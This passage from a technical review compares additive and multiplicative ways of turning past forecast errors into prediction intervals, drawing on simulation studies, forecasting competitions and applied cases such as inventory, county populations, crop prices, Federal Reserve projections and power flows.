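These results support the multiplicative scheme only indirectly. The bootstrap draws ratios from a fitted distribution, not from past ratios, and every fitted model includes the true process as a special case. The expected value also stays close to its average. In the simpler design with exponential ratios, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is only 0.17, so few forecasts are far enough from the usual level for scaling to make a large difference.

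### Adding against scaling

None of these time-series experiments compares additive and multiplicative intervals made from the same past errors. The closest comparison is a regression simulation by Dewolf and colleagues. In it, unscaled errors gave too much coverage in low-noise cases and too little in high-noise ones, while errors divided by the true standard deviation gave about 90% coverage in both. But the simulated cases were independent and the true standard deviation was known, whereas a forecaster using the multiplicative scheme has to divide by a forecast, which has its own errors.

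A direct comparison of the two schemes would need positive series whose forecasts range widely, since the schemes differ little near the usual level. If noise is normal and proportional to the forecast, an additive 90% interval covers about 83% of outcomes when the forecast is 20% above the usual one. This seven-point loss is not much larger than the chance variation between lists of 40 errors, which gives the coverage of a correct 90% interval a standard deviation of nearly five points. A simulation can average out this variation over thousands of runs, but it would have to report coverage separately for high and low forecasts, and the published tables do not.

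## Tests on collections of real time series

Researchers test intervals on real data by holding out the last few values of many series, building intervals from the earlier values and calculating the share of held-out values that fall inside. This share includes the effects of wrong models, turning points and outliers, which the simulations mostly left out. Because it averages over all the series, it can hide poor coverage at particular forecast levels.

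### Telephone lines

Williams and Goodman tested their method on monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. They collected forecast errors by rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window. Chatfield reports in *Prediction intervals* that the errors looked more like a gamma distribution than a normal one. A gamma distribution has one long tail, so a normal formula would have misplaced the interval limits. Williams and Goodman instead used the percentiles of the recorded errors, and Chatfield calls the results promising.

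Few forecasters followed them. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, knew of no application of the method since 1971 and attributed this to the tedium of refitting the model at every date. The telephone study covers only one kind of series. Chatfield does not describe a comparison with ratios or coverage for different numbers of lines.

### The M-competition series

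Much of the older evidence comes from the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest with 1,001 annual, quarterly and monthly series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (Makridakis and others, 1987) found that the share of values outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share in the data used for fitting, but much higher in later data for the great majority of series, horizons and forecasting methods. *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) found that the differences between residuals and later errors were large and somewhat variable. Multiplying all residuals by one standard factor would therefore not correct them reliably.

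Gardner measured the shortfall in four steps:

1. Hide the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series.
2. Fit an exponential smoothing model with a damped trend to the rest.
3. Without refitting, forecast one period ahead throughout the fitted data, then two periods ahead, and so on, and compute the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon.
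4. Multiply each standard deviation by a constant to get the margin.

For a normal 95% interval the constant is 1.96. Gardner's alternative uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/*k*² of any distribution with a finite variance lies more than *k* standard deviations from its mean. Setting 1/*k*² to 5% gives *k* = 4.47, so the Chebyshev interval is 2.3 times as wide as the normal one. At 90% the constants are 3.16 and 1.645. These are the shares of hidden values inside the intervals, for a sample of 111 series and for the full collection:

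| Series | Target | Normal | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 90% | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| 111 | 95% | 79.1% | 95.8% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 72.7% | 91.8% |
| 1,001 | 95% | 78.2% | 96.4% |

Other models had the same problem as Gardner's smoothing model. Lusk and Belhadjali had found that 95% intervals from ARMA models, a subset of the ARIMA family, contained only about 80% of later values in the same 111 series.

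Residuals are smaller than forecast errors partly because the fitted model absorbs some of the noise, but this effect should fade as series get longer. In the 111 series, normal 95% intervals covered 57.3% of later values when the model was fitted to fewer than 20 observations and 79.8% when it was fitted to more than 60. The remaining gap of 15 points must have other causes, such as wrong models, changes in the series and non-normal errors.

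The later errors included more extreme values than a wider normal distribution would produce. If they had been normal with a larger spread, their standard deviation would have to be about 1.56 times that of the fitted errors to lower coverage from 95% to 79.1%. The Chebyshev interval would then have covered 99.6% of them, but it covered only 95.8%.

Changes in trend are one source of such values. Gardner shows a quarterly series whose trend changed drastically soon after the forecast date. The Chebyshev intervals contained all eight held-out values, but the normal intervals contained only three. One change in a series can cause several misses in a row, so 1,001 series provide much less independent evidence than their total number of forecasts suggests.

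The ratio of errors on new data to residuals can be larger than in these series. Chatfield cites neural networks fitted to a standard airline data set. The standard deviation of their one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the training data. The ratio was even larger for networks with more parameters, which fitted the training data better but forecast worse.

The Chebyshev interval came close to its target coverage because its extra width happened to offset the larger errors. Gardner warns that this may not happen in other data, and it didn't happen in the annual series, where the 95% interval covered 83.3%. Chatfield adds that such wide intervals can have little practical use except to show that the future is very uncertain. He mentions Granger's proposal to report 50% intervals instead, which are easier to calibrate, but dislikes an interval with only an even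 chance of containing the future value.

In Gardner's results for the full collection, coverage of the normal 95% interval fell from 86.2% one period ahead to 71.8% six periods ahead, then rose to 77.2% at seven. The rise reflects a change in the mix of series, because the annual series, which have the lowest coverage in the 111-series sample, drop out after six periods.

Gardner reports coverage by horizon, type of data and length of series, but not by the level of the forecast. Gardner used additive margins, one in units for each horizon, and didn't test ratios. Part of the gap between 95% and 79% coverage may therefore come from noise that grows with the level. Suppose a series grew steadily by 65% over the fitting period, with noise proportional to its level. The pooled residuals would then have a standard deviation about 20% below that of the current noise, and an additive 95% interval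 would cover about 88% of the next values. That would explain less than half of the gap.

### Growth curves

A growth curve describes a quantity that grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, such as the number of people who own a new product. Meade and Islam (1995) compared three ways to make prediction intervals for such curves. According to Chatfield, they found the bootstrap intervals "far too narrow". Chatfield also notes that a growth curve is nonlinear in its parameters and that it isn't obvious what error structure to assume.

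The wrong error structure can make intervals far too narrow here because the forecasts lie far above most of the past data. Suppose yearly sales have been about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 thousand, with noise of 5% of the level, and the curve's forecast for next year is 60 thousand. The pooled residuals have a standard deviation of about 750 units, but next year's noise has a standard deviation of 3,000. Even if the curve is exactly right, an additive 90% interval covers only about 32% of outcomes. Resampling ratios would fix this problem, but it would not correct a curve that levels off in the wrong place.

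Chatfield does not mention a comparison of additive and proportional errors in this study, or coverage by level, so the cause of the narrow intervals is unclear. He also says that practitioners tend to suppress poor bootstrap results. If so, published results make the bootstrap look better than it is.

### Residuals against out-of-sample errors in 14,407 series

Zaborowski and colleagues ran a much larger test on monthly series from the later M4 competition. They used the last 324 observations (27 years) of every series that was long enough, except for four that had not changed in six years. This left 14,407 series. They forecast each of the last 12 months at every horizon from one to twelve months, using Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. That gave more than two million forecasts for each combination of model and method.

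The benchmark was each model's own normal distribution. Four other methods built a distribution from past errors: the additive scheme with signed errors, a symmetric conformal version with absolute errors, quantile regression on the forecast, and GARCH. Each had one version using in-sample residuals and another using one-step out-of-sample errors. The table shows how much each version reduced the CRPS, averaged over the twelve horizons.

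| Method | Errors | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, signed errors | In-sample | 3.10% | 3.25% | 3.52% |
| | Out-of-sample | 2.58% | 1.76% | 3.15% |
| Additive, absolute errors | In-sample | 2.56% | 3.14% | 3.67% |
| | Out-of-sample | 2.33% | 1.79% | 3.37% |
| Quantile regression | In-sample | 4.59% | 0.52% | 4.53% |
| | Out-of-sample | 3.48% | 2.30% | 3.91% |
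| GARCH | In-sample | 2.08% | 0.21% | 2.67% |
| | Out-of-sample | 1.15% | 0.02% | 1.78% |

All 24 versions improved on the benchmark on average, by up to 4.6%. In-sample residuals did better than out-of-sample errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. The exception was quantile regression with exponential smoothing.

#### Why residuals did so well

Zaborowski and colleagues rescaled the residuals to the standard deviation that the model's formula gives for each horizon, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the M-competition studies. With signed errors, the rescaled additive distribution has the same standard deviation as the benchmark, so its gain of 3.1% to 3.5% comes from the shape of the residuals and any shift in the centre. If the formula underestimates the spread, these intervals are also too narrow.

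The series were also very long. If the model is right, one with 5 parameters and 312 observations has forecast errors only about 1.6% larger than its residuals. Gardner's monthly series had 68 fitted observations on average, and the annual series had fewer than 20.

The out-of-sample versions started from month 73, so they had 72 fewer errors than the in-sample versions, and Zaborowski and colleagues say that this may account for part of the difference. The earliest out-of-sample errors also came from models fitted to only 72 months of data, and these models are less accurate than the one that makes the final forecast.

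The out-of-sample errors had the further disadvantage of all being one-step errors, so both versions relied on the forecasting model to determine how uncertainty grows at longer horizons. The advantage of in-sample residuals generally increased with the horizon. With exponential smoothing, GARCH with out-of-sample errors ranked best one month ahead, and quantile regression with out-of-sample errors ranked best three months ahead. In-sample versions ranked best from six months on. The test did not include the direct method, which would have captured any bias that builds up over twelve months.

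#### What CRPS can miss

Zaborowski and colleagues measured CRPS and did not report coverage, and an interval can be much too narrow without raising the CRPS much. Suppose the outcomes and the forecast distribution are both normal with the same centre, but the forecast's standard deviation is 20% too small. Its 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes, yet its average CRPS is only 1.1% worse than that of the true distribution. If the standard deviation is 36% too small, a 95% interval covers 79% of outcomes, the same coverage as in the M-competition, and the CRPS is 3.9% worse.

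A gain of 3% or 4% is therefore large for this score. But it doesn't show that the 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes, because a forecast distribution with a better shape or centre can produce the same gain. Someone who needs the whole distribution can rely on these results more than a planner who needs a particular upper limit.

#### Evidence on the level

Quantile regression is the only method in the study whose interval width depends on the forecast. It beat the additive scheme with signed errors in five of six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that some dependence on the level is useful in monthly data. It doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because quantile regression can also correct bias in the point forecast by shifting the centre of the distribution by different amounts at high and low forecasts.

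Quantile regression lost only in-sample with exponential smoothing, perhaps because the level was counted twice. Nine of the 15 smoothing models the software chose from have multiplicative errors, so their formula gives a larger standard deviation at a higher level. The in-sample versions divide that standard deviation by the standard deviation of all the residuals. For a series that has grown to twice its usual level with proportional noise, this ratio is about 2. Scaling by it gives an additive distribution roughly the right width, but quantile regression has already doubled its width, so its distribution ends up about twice as wide as it should be. The out-of-sample versions divide by the model's one-step standard deviation at the same date, so the level largely cancels. This would also help explain why the additive scheme gained so much more from in-sample residuals with exponential smoothing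 than with the other two models. Zaborowski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They included no scheme that resamples ratios and did not break down their scores by the level of the forecast. Their data would allow such a breakdown, because the test covers 172,884 months at each horizon. Even if only one forecast in fifty were 50% above the series' usual level, there would be about 3,500 of them at each horizon.

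### Conformal intervals for monthly sales

Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, counted how often actual sales fell outside the prediction intervals. The study used more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries, in entertainment, fashion, restaurants and electronics. An automatically chosen ARIMA model forecast each series up to 12 months ahead, and eight methods turned the forecasts into 90% intervals.

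| Method | Source of the margin | Reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split conformal | Past absolute errors, one list per horizon | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Past errors, with a target level that moves after each hit or miss | Yes |
| AcMCP | A margin that grows after misses, plus a forecast of the next error | Yes |
| Global conformal | Absolute errors of other series, at a stricter level | Yes |
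| Normal formula | The ARIMA model's variance | Yes |
| Nixtla's conformal intervals | Errors from past test windows | No |
| EnbPI | Leave-one-out errors from an ensemble of models | No |
| SPCI | Predicted quantiles of the next error, given recent errors | No |

Sabashvili ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer limit. In the first round, multi-step split conformal, adaptive conformal inference and the normal formula scored better than the rest, with no significant difference among the three. On a larger set of series, multi-step split conformal came first and the normal formula second.

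Multi-step split conformal is the direct method with additive, symmetric margins, so this is good evidence for collecting errors separately at each horizon. The normal formula's success is more surprising, since nominal 95% intervals from similar formulas covered only about 80% of outcomes in the M-competition. Sales series may be easier to model, or the ARIMA software may choose better models than forecasters did in the 1980s. Either way, the coverage shortfall in one collection is a poor guide to the shortfall in another.

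Every conformal method in the benchmark uses unscaled errors, and Sabashvili does not break down coverage by sales level. That breakdown would matter most for the global method, which pools absolute errors across series. If those errors are in sales units, a shop that sells 50 items a month gets the same margin as one that sells 50,000. Coverage can then average 90% even if the intervals contain every month of the small shop's sales and too few months of the large shop's.

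### Too few errors, or errors that change

Nixtla's shortfall probably comes from its default settings, which Sabashvili kept. *pyconformal* (2026), a paper on a competing software package, found that Nixtla's library uses only two past errors by default. By the rank argument, even the larger of two absolute errors gives only 2/3 coverage. The library also interpolates between the errors, which lowers expected coverage to about 63%.

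The *pyconformal* tests used the same point forecasts for every interval on three real series: daily US births, the daily flow of the Saugeen River and hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. The forecasts ran up to 7 days or 24 hours ahead from 1,500 successive dates. These are the coverages of the 90% intervals:

| Series | 2 past errors | 10 past errors | All known errors |
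|---|---|---|---|
| US births | 61.1% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Saugeen River | 66.0% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Victoria electricity | 64.7% | 82.4% | 90.8% |

The first two columns come from Nixtla's library and the last from *pyconformal*, which also uses the exact rank instead of interpolating. With ten errors, interpolation alone would lower coverage to about 83%, so the results are close to what the counting argument predicts. The paper notes that its three series are only an illustration. All of these intervals are additive and symmetric.

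A long list of errors doesn't guarantee the right coverage. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, tested 2,217 series recorded at intervals from a minute to a day. The forecast was the latest value, and the margin came from past absolute changes, starting with 800 observations. Nominal 95% intervals for one step ahead covered 91% of outcomes on average. With so many errors, the rank rule is almost exact when the errors are exchangeable, so the four-point shortfall must come from errors that were not, for example because volatility rose during the test.

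Some methods that adjust to recent errors had better Winkler scores than this simple interval, but no better coverage, with 90% for adaptive conformal inference and 89% for SPCI. Manokhin also tested the simple intervals on six other data sets, 24 hours or 30 days ahead. These intervals were not widened with the horizon, and they covered only 84% to 85%. All the simple intervals were additive, and Manokhin reports coverage by horizon but not by level.

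### Electricity prices

Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, tested intervals around the next-hour price forecasts that Australia's electricity market operator publishes without intervals. They averaged these into four 15-minute forecasts and applied five conformal methods in five regions during April 2026. Each method started from 192 errors (two days' worth) at each horizon and then produced about 2,400 intervals per horizon. The table gives the results for 90% intervals in two regions, pooled over the four horizons, with widths and Winkler scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

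| Method | New South Wales: coverage | Mean width | Winkler score | South Australia: coverage | Mean width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of errors | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 | 87.5% | 101.1 | 195.3 |
| Recent errors weighted more | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 | 89.8% | 109.0 | 180.9 |
| Adaptive level | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 | 89.9% | infinite | infinite |
| PID control | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 | 88.0% | 97.0 | 212.3 |
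| AcMCP | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 | 88.8% | 87.7 | 186.1 |

Here PID control adjusts the margin after each hit or miss and adds a forecast of the next error. The plain list of past errors had the best Winkler score in New South Wales. In South Australia its coverage fell below 90%, and giving recent errors more weight improved both coverage and the Winkler score. The adaptive method produced infinite widths in four of the five regions because it responds to repeated misses by raising its target level until no finite margin is large enough.

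Coverage was close to 90% over the month, but Wang and Girolimetto found that it fluctuated noticeably over a rolling window of 100 intervals (25 hours), because price volatility changed over time.

All five methods add signed errors to the forecast. The multiplicative scheme couldn't be used because prices in New South Wales ranged from −20 to 204 dollars. The additive scheme can still fail at high prices, but Wang and Girolimetto report coverage by horizon, region and time, not by price. Grouping the errors by forecast price would show whether the margins are too narrow when prices are high.

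### Additive and relative errors on the same data

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes incidentally from the *pyconformal* paper's audit of other software. The Python package conformal-tights makes one interval from absolute residuals and another from relative residuals, then returns the narrower one for each new case. The paper tested the package on five public data sets with 5,000 training rows each. At a 90% target, the two intervals covered 90.6% and 91.3% of cases on their own, but the narrower of the two covered only 87.2%.

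This can happen because the level of the forecast determines which interval is narrower. In the worked example with ten past forecasts, the additive interval is narrower than the multiplicative one for forecasts above 125 and wider for forecasts below it. So whichever scheme is right, the rule uses the wrong one exactly where its interval is too narrow.

The data sets are ordinary regression tables, not time series, and the audit does not report coverage by size of prediction, so the average coverage of 90.6% and 91.3% can't show which kind of residual suits the data better. But given the loss of about four points, a forecaster who computes both intervals should choose between them using past errors at different levels, not by their width.

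## Evidence from forecasts used in planning and policy

Researchers made most of the forecasts in the benchmark tests specifically for those tests. A company or public agency that keeps its past forecasts has a record of the errors that affected its decisions, and it has to choose how to apply those errors to the next forecast. The five cases in this section cover product sales, county populations, crop prices, the US economy and power flows.

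### Safety stock in proportion to the forecast

Safety stock is the extra inventory a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast. The consumer-goods company that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied set its safety stock at a fixed number of days of forecast sales, which is a multiplicative rule. It calculated the number with a textbook formula, multiplying the standard deviation of weekly forecast errors by the square root of the lead time. The rule therefore assumes that weekly errors are independent and that their size is proportional to the forecast.

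The researchers measured errors for 153 products from 2021 to 2024 and kept 2025 for testing. The company fixes its production plan four weeks ahead, so an order placed today has to cover demand in the four weeks after that. The researchers therefore added up the errors for those four weeks, using the forecasts available on the day of the order.

Neither assumption in the company's rule held across the product range. For 50.3% of the products, the correlation between one week's forecast error and the next was strongly positive (above about 0.25), with an average of 0.35 and a maximum of 0.69 among these products. The square-root formula doubles the weekly standard deviation for a four-week lead time. If the correlation is 0.35 and decays geometrically at longer lags, the correct multiple is 2.58, so the formula's safety stock is 23% too small.

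Error variance detectably depended on the forecast for 47.1% of products, with evidence ranging from marginal to overwhelming. For the rest, there was no clear reason in the data to hold more safety stock at a peak.

The researchers' method fits a separate error distribution to each product and scales it with the square-root variance formula described earlier. The method then sets the stock to reach a fill rate of 98%, where the fill rate is the share of requested units that the company can supply. The researchers compared the two rules by simulating production and inventory with the demand of 2025:

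| | Company's rule | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average inventory (units) | 287,704 | 259,334 |
| Average peak inventory (units) | 366,747 | 296,682 |
| Fill rate | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Weeks without a stockout | 96.1% | 95.3% |

Average inventory fell by 9.9% and peak inventory by 19.1%. The larger cut at the peak is consistent with the proportional rule overstocking many products in their busy season. Service barely changed. The fill rate rose when every unit counted equally but fell by 0.3 percentage points when every product counted equally, though the fall was not statistically significant.

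Little of the saving came from the scaling. When the researchers removed the scaling and kept everything else, leaving an additive scheme, neither inventory nor the fill rate changed significantly on average. The effect of scaling on the fill rate was about 0.9 points higher for a product at the 75th percentile of evidence for forecast-dependent variance than for one at the 25th. That result was barely significant (p = 0.044), and a simpler split of the products into two groups showed no significant difference.

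The other changes therefore matter more. The researchers report that one of them, a filter that selects which past errors to use, cut inventory by 7.0% on its own compared with the company's original formula.

The researchers also excluded 65 of the company's 218 products. Some were too new, some had forecasts so optimistic that the method could give a negative safety stock, and others would have needed more than a month of sales in reserve. These products made up only about 4% of production volume, but their forecasts are probably among the least reliable.

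### County populations and percentage errors

A county of 3,000 people and one of a million can't share a margin in people, so demographers usually work with percentages. Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, recreated a century of forecasts for 2,482 US counties from the censuses of 1900 to 2000:

1. Extrapolate each county's trend over the previous 20 years with seven simple methods, drop the highest and lowest results, and average the other five.
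2. Compare the forecasts with the census 10, 20 and 30 years later, and express each error as a percentage of the census count, ignoring its sign.
3. Find the 90th percentile of these errors across all counties.
4. Use it as the margin for the next forecast of the same length, and count how many counties fall inside.

On average, about 91% of counties fell inside the 90% margins at all three horizons. The typical margins were wide, at 22% for ten years, 41% for twenty and 63% for thirty.

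Because these margins are percentages of the actual population, the interval they imply extends further above the forecast than below it. For a forecast of 10,000, a margin of 22.2% gives an interval from 10,000/1.222 to 10,000/0.778, or about 8,180 to 12,850. The 30-year margin gives an interval from about 6,100 to 27,300. For the smallest counties, the 30-year margin from the 1950 census was 125%, which gives no upper limit.

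Percentage errors were not the same at every size, however. These are the ten-year results, averaged over the decades:

| Population at the time of the forecast | 90th percentile of errors | Coverage with the group's own margin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 38.5% | 91.3% |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 23.9% | 90.3% |
| 15,000 to 50,000 | 19.3% | 90.9% |
| Over 50,000 | 19.2% | 92.0% |

Coverage is close to 90% in every row because the researchers gave each size group its own margin. If errors are roughly normal, a single margin of 22.2% for all counties would cover only about 66% of the smallest and 94% of the largest. Percentage errors are smaller in larger counties, so absolute errors grow more slowly than population. If typical counties in the smallest and largest groups had 3,000 and 100,000 people, the figures would imply a γ of about 0.8. The multiplicative scheme is a much better starting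 point here than the additive one, but it still needs grouping by size.

Separate margins worked less well when counties were grouped by growth rate. At ten years, coverage averaged 84% among counties that had been shrinking by more than 10% a decade and 93% among those growing by more than 25%.

Rayer and colleagues ignored the sign of the errors because the bias was unstable. The ten-year forecasts for 1980 were 9.5% too low on average, and those for 1990 were 4.0% too high. Resampling signed past errors would have shifted the 1990 intervals up when they should have been lower.

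### Farm prices with both kinds of error

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecasts the average price that farmers will receive for each crop over a marketing year and updates the forecast monthly. For decades it published a range without stating a probability. In a survey, the staff who made the corn and soybean ranges reported an average confidence of about 80% before the harvest and 90% after it. From 1980 to 2006, the ranges published before harvest for corn and wheat contained the final price only 46% of the time.

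The US Department of Agriculture's price forecasts combine models with expert judgement, so no formula gives their variance. In *Empirical Confidence Intervals for WASDE Forecasts of Corn, Soybean, and Wheat Prices*, Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good (2009) built intervals from the department's past errors. They started with 15 years of errors for each month of the forecasting cycle, added limits estimated from those errors to the midpoint of the next year's forecast, and repeated this for the 12 years to 2006/07.

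*Empirical confidence intervals for USDA commodity price forecasts* (Isengildina-Massa, Irwin and Good, 2011) reports that the intervals closest to the plain additive scheme, which use the sorted errors directly, contained the final price 66% of the time before harvest and 84% after, against targets of 80% and 90%. Most of this shortfall comes from having only 15 to 26 past errors. With so few errors and the ranks used in the paper, exchangeable errors would give average coverage of about 71% and 81%. Smoothing the errors into a continuous curve widened the intervals and raised coverage to 77% and 92%.

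The 2009 report is unusual because it also built intervals from percentage errors in the same archive. Coverage was similar for both kinds of interval, probably because most new forecasts were close to the usual price level. Prices then jumped from the autumn of 2006, and the two sets of 80% intervals for the May 2007 forecasts diverged. The last column gives the midpoint of the department's updated forecast five months later.

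| Crop | May 2007 midpoint | From errors in dollars | From percentage errors | October 2007 midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $3.40 | $2.98 to $3.99 | $2.73 to $4.34 | $3.20 |
| Soybeans | $7.00 | $5.98 to $8.24 | $5.93 to $8.61 | $8.35 |
| Wheat | $4.65 | $4.13 to $5.37 | $4.00 to $5.77 | $6.10 |

The percentage interval for corn is 59% wider than the dollar interval. By October, the soybean forecast had risen above the dollar interval but was still within the percentage interval, and the wheat forecast had risen above both. This slightly favours percentages, but it covers only one season, and October's figures were still forecasts.

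In May 2019 the USDA replaced its price forecast ranges with a single price. In *Incorporating Uncertainty into USDA Commodity Price Forecasts*, Adjemian, Bruno and Robe (2019) argue for publishing a full distribution and simulate one over 21 years. At some points in the forecasting cycle, past errors added useful information to the volatility implied by option prices. Option prices reflect what traders expect now, so using them can widen an interval before any large error has occurred.

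### The Federal Reserve's error ranges

The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) reports projections of economic growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate by members of the committee that sets US interest rates. Its "range" runs from the lowest individual projection to the highest, so it measures disagreement between members. The Federal Reserve uses past forecast errors to show how uncertain the projections are.

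*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the Federal Open Market Committee's median projections are given error bands. For each variable and horizon, the procedure averages the root mean squared errors of six forecasters over the previous 20 years. The forecasters include the committee, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office and surveys of private economists. The average is added to the median projection to get the upper bound and subtracted from it to get the lower bound. For example, the typical error for inflation more than a year ahead is about 1 percentage point, so a projection of 2% gets a band of about 1% to 3%.

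If errors are normal and unbiased, such a band covers 68% of outcomes. For the committee's projections since late 2007, the bands contained 72% of outcomes for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation.

The additive scheme suits growth and inflation because both can be close to zero or negative, which rules out ratios. For growth, adding errors to the rate also has nearly the same effect as multiplying the level of GDP by a ratio, because an error of one percentage point in a year's growth is an error of about 1% in the level.

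The interest rate can't fall far below zero, so a symmetric band around a low projection includes impossible values. Reifschneider and Tulip discuss cutting the band off at zero, although the public might then think the committee had ruled out negative rates. Unemployment is also asymmetric. When it has been between 4% and 5% for a long time, it often jumps in a recession but almost never falls noticeably below 4%.

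The procedure doesn't shift the bands for past bias. Forecasts of short-term interest rates had been too high on average since the mid-1980s, but Reifschneider and Tulip expect forecasters to learn from such mistakes. They also chose a root mean squared error over quantiles partly because the archive is short. Australia's central bank uses quantiles. With 20 errors, a 70% interval would run from the 4th smallest to the 17th, and by the rank argument it would cover a new exchangeable error only 62% of the time.

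### Errors that grow with transmission capacity

Statnett, which operates Norway's power grid, needs prediction intervals for the extra power that will flow through the undersea cables to Denmark after a balancing market settles. The uncertainty of this flow depends on something other than its size. Statnett's software checks the grid for overloads some minutes before the market settles. Imports count as positive and exports as negative. The cables' available capacity in each direction, which is known in advance, limits the flow.

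The forecast is almost always right when the permitted range is narrow, but its errors are large when the range is wide. A forecast of zero may therefore be certain, because the cable has no spare capacity, or very uncertain, because prices on both sides are similar. The multiplicative scheme would give an interval of zero width in both cases.

In 2026 Statnett compared ten methods for 80% prediction intervals, using about 5,600 forecasts covering 58 days. Six of the methods are listed below, with interval widths in megawatts. The interval score is the Winkler score, so lower is better.

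| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample residuals | 74% | 146 | 307 |
| Out-of-sample errors | 80% | 175 | 301 |
| Errors grouped by size of forecast | 78% | 153 | 301 |
| Latest 20 errors | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Absolute errors divided by a predicted size | 78% | 155 | 269 |
| Quantile regression with decision trees | 80% | 151 | 218 |

Grouping by the forecast made the intervals narrower but didn't improve the score. The two best methods use all the available predictors, including capacity. Truncating the quantile-regression intervals at the capacity limits improved the score again, to 214. In operation, an interval that includes impossible flows can make the software act against overloads that can't happen.

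These results cover one connection over two months. They are good evidence that forecast size is the wrong variable to scale by here, but they don't show how the methods rank on other cables or in other seasons.

### How much evidence an archive contains

An archive can hold thousands of forecast errors but cover few independent periods. If county errors were independent, chance would change coverage by less than one percentage point from one decade to the next. Ten-year coverage instead ranged from 80% for 1980 to 98.5% for 1990, because a national shift in migration or birth rates affects many counties at once. The study's effective sample size is therefore closer to seven, the number of decades, than to 17,000, the number of forecasts.

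The farm-price test covers 12 years for each crop, and the monthly forecasts within a year all predict the same final price, so each crop has only 12 outcomes. The coverage test that Isengildina-Massa and colleagues used doesn't reject a target of 80% at the 5% level when 7 to 11 of the 12 fall inside the intervals. Observed coverage could therefore be as low as 58% and still be "not significantly different from 80%". The consumer-goods simulation ran for 52 years but repeated the demand of 2025 each time, so it adds only one year of evidence.

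Forecasting methods and definitions also change. The Federal Reserve's committee has switched its measure of inflation several times since 1979, which is one reason the error ranges rely on other forecasters. Rayer and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the same seven methods to the whole century, but their errors come from simple extrapolations, not from the forecasts that counties used for planning.

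Human judgement makes past forecast errors a less reliable guide to future ones, because people react to their mistakes. People also change plans after a forecast is made. The consumer-goods company reached its 98% fill rate partly by rescheduling production at short notice, which the simulation leaves out, so the simulated service levels may understate what either stock rule would achieve in practice.

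The most damaging errors may be unlike any in the archive of past errors. In 2025, promotions not included in the forecasts caused unusually large errors for two of the consumer-goods company's best-selling products. They accounted for about 35% of the units that went unsupplied under the new method. Without them, the method's fill rate would have been 98.2% instead of 97.4%.

Forecasters also have to decide whether to include errors from past shocks. The consumer-goods researchers left out 2020 because of the pandemic. The European Central Bank drops errors larger than two standard deviations, which would reduce the standard deviation by 12% if the errors were normally distributed. The Federal Reserve keeps the financial crisis in its 20-year window, so its ranges for growth and unemployment became much wider after 2008. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that this assumes one such crisis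 every twenty years. Twenty years of errors are too few to test that assumption.
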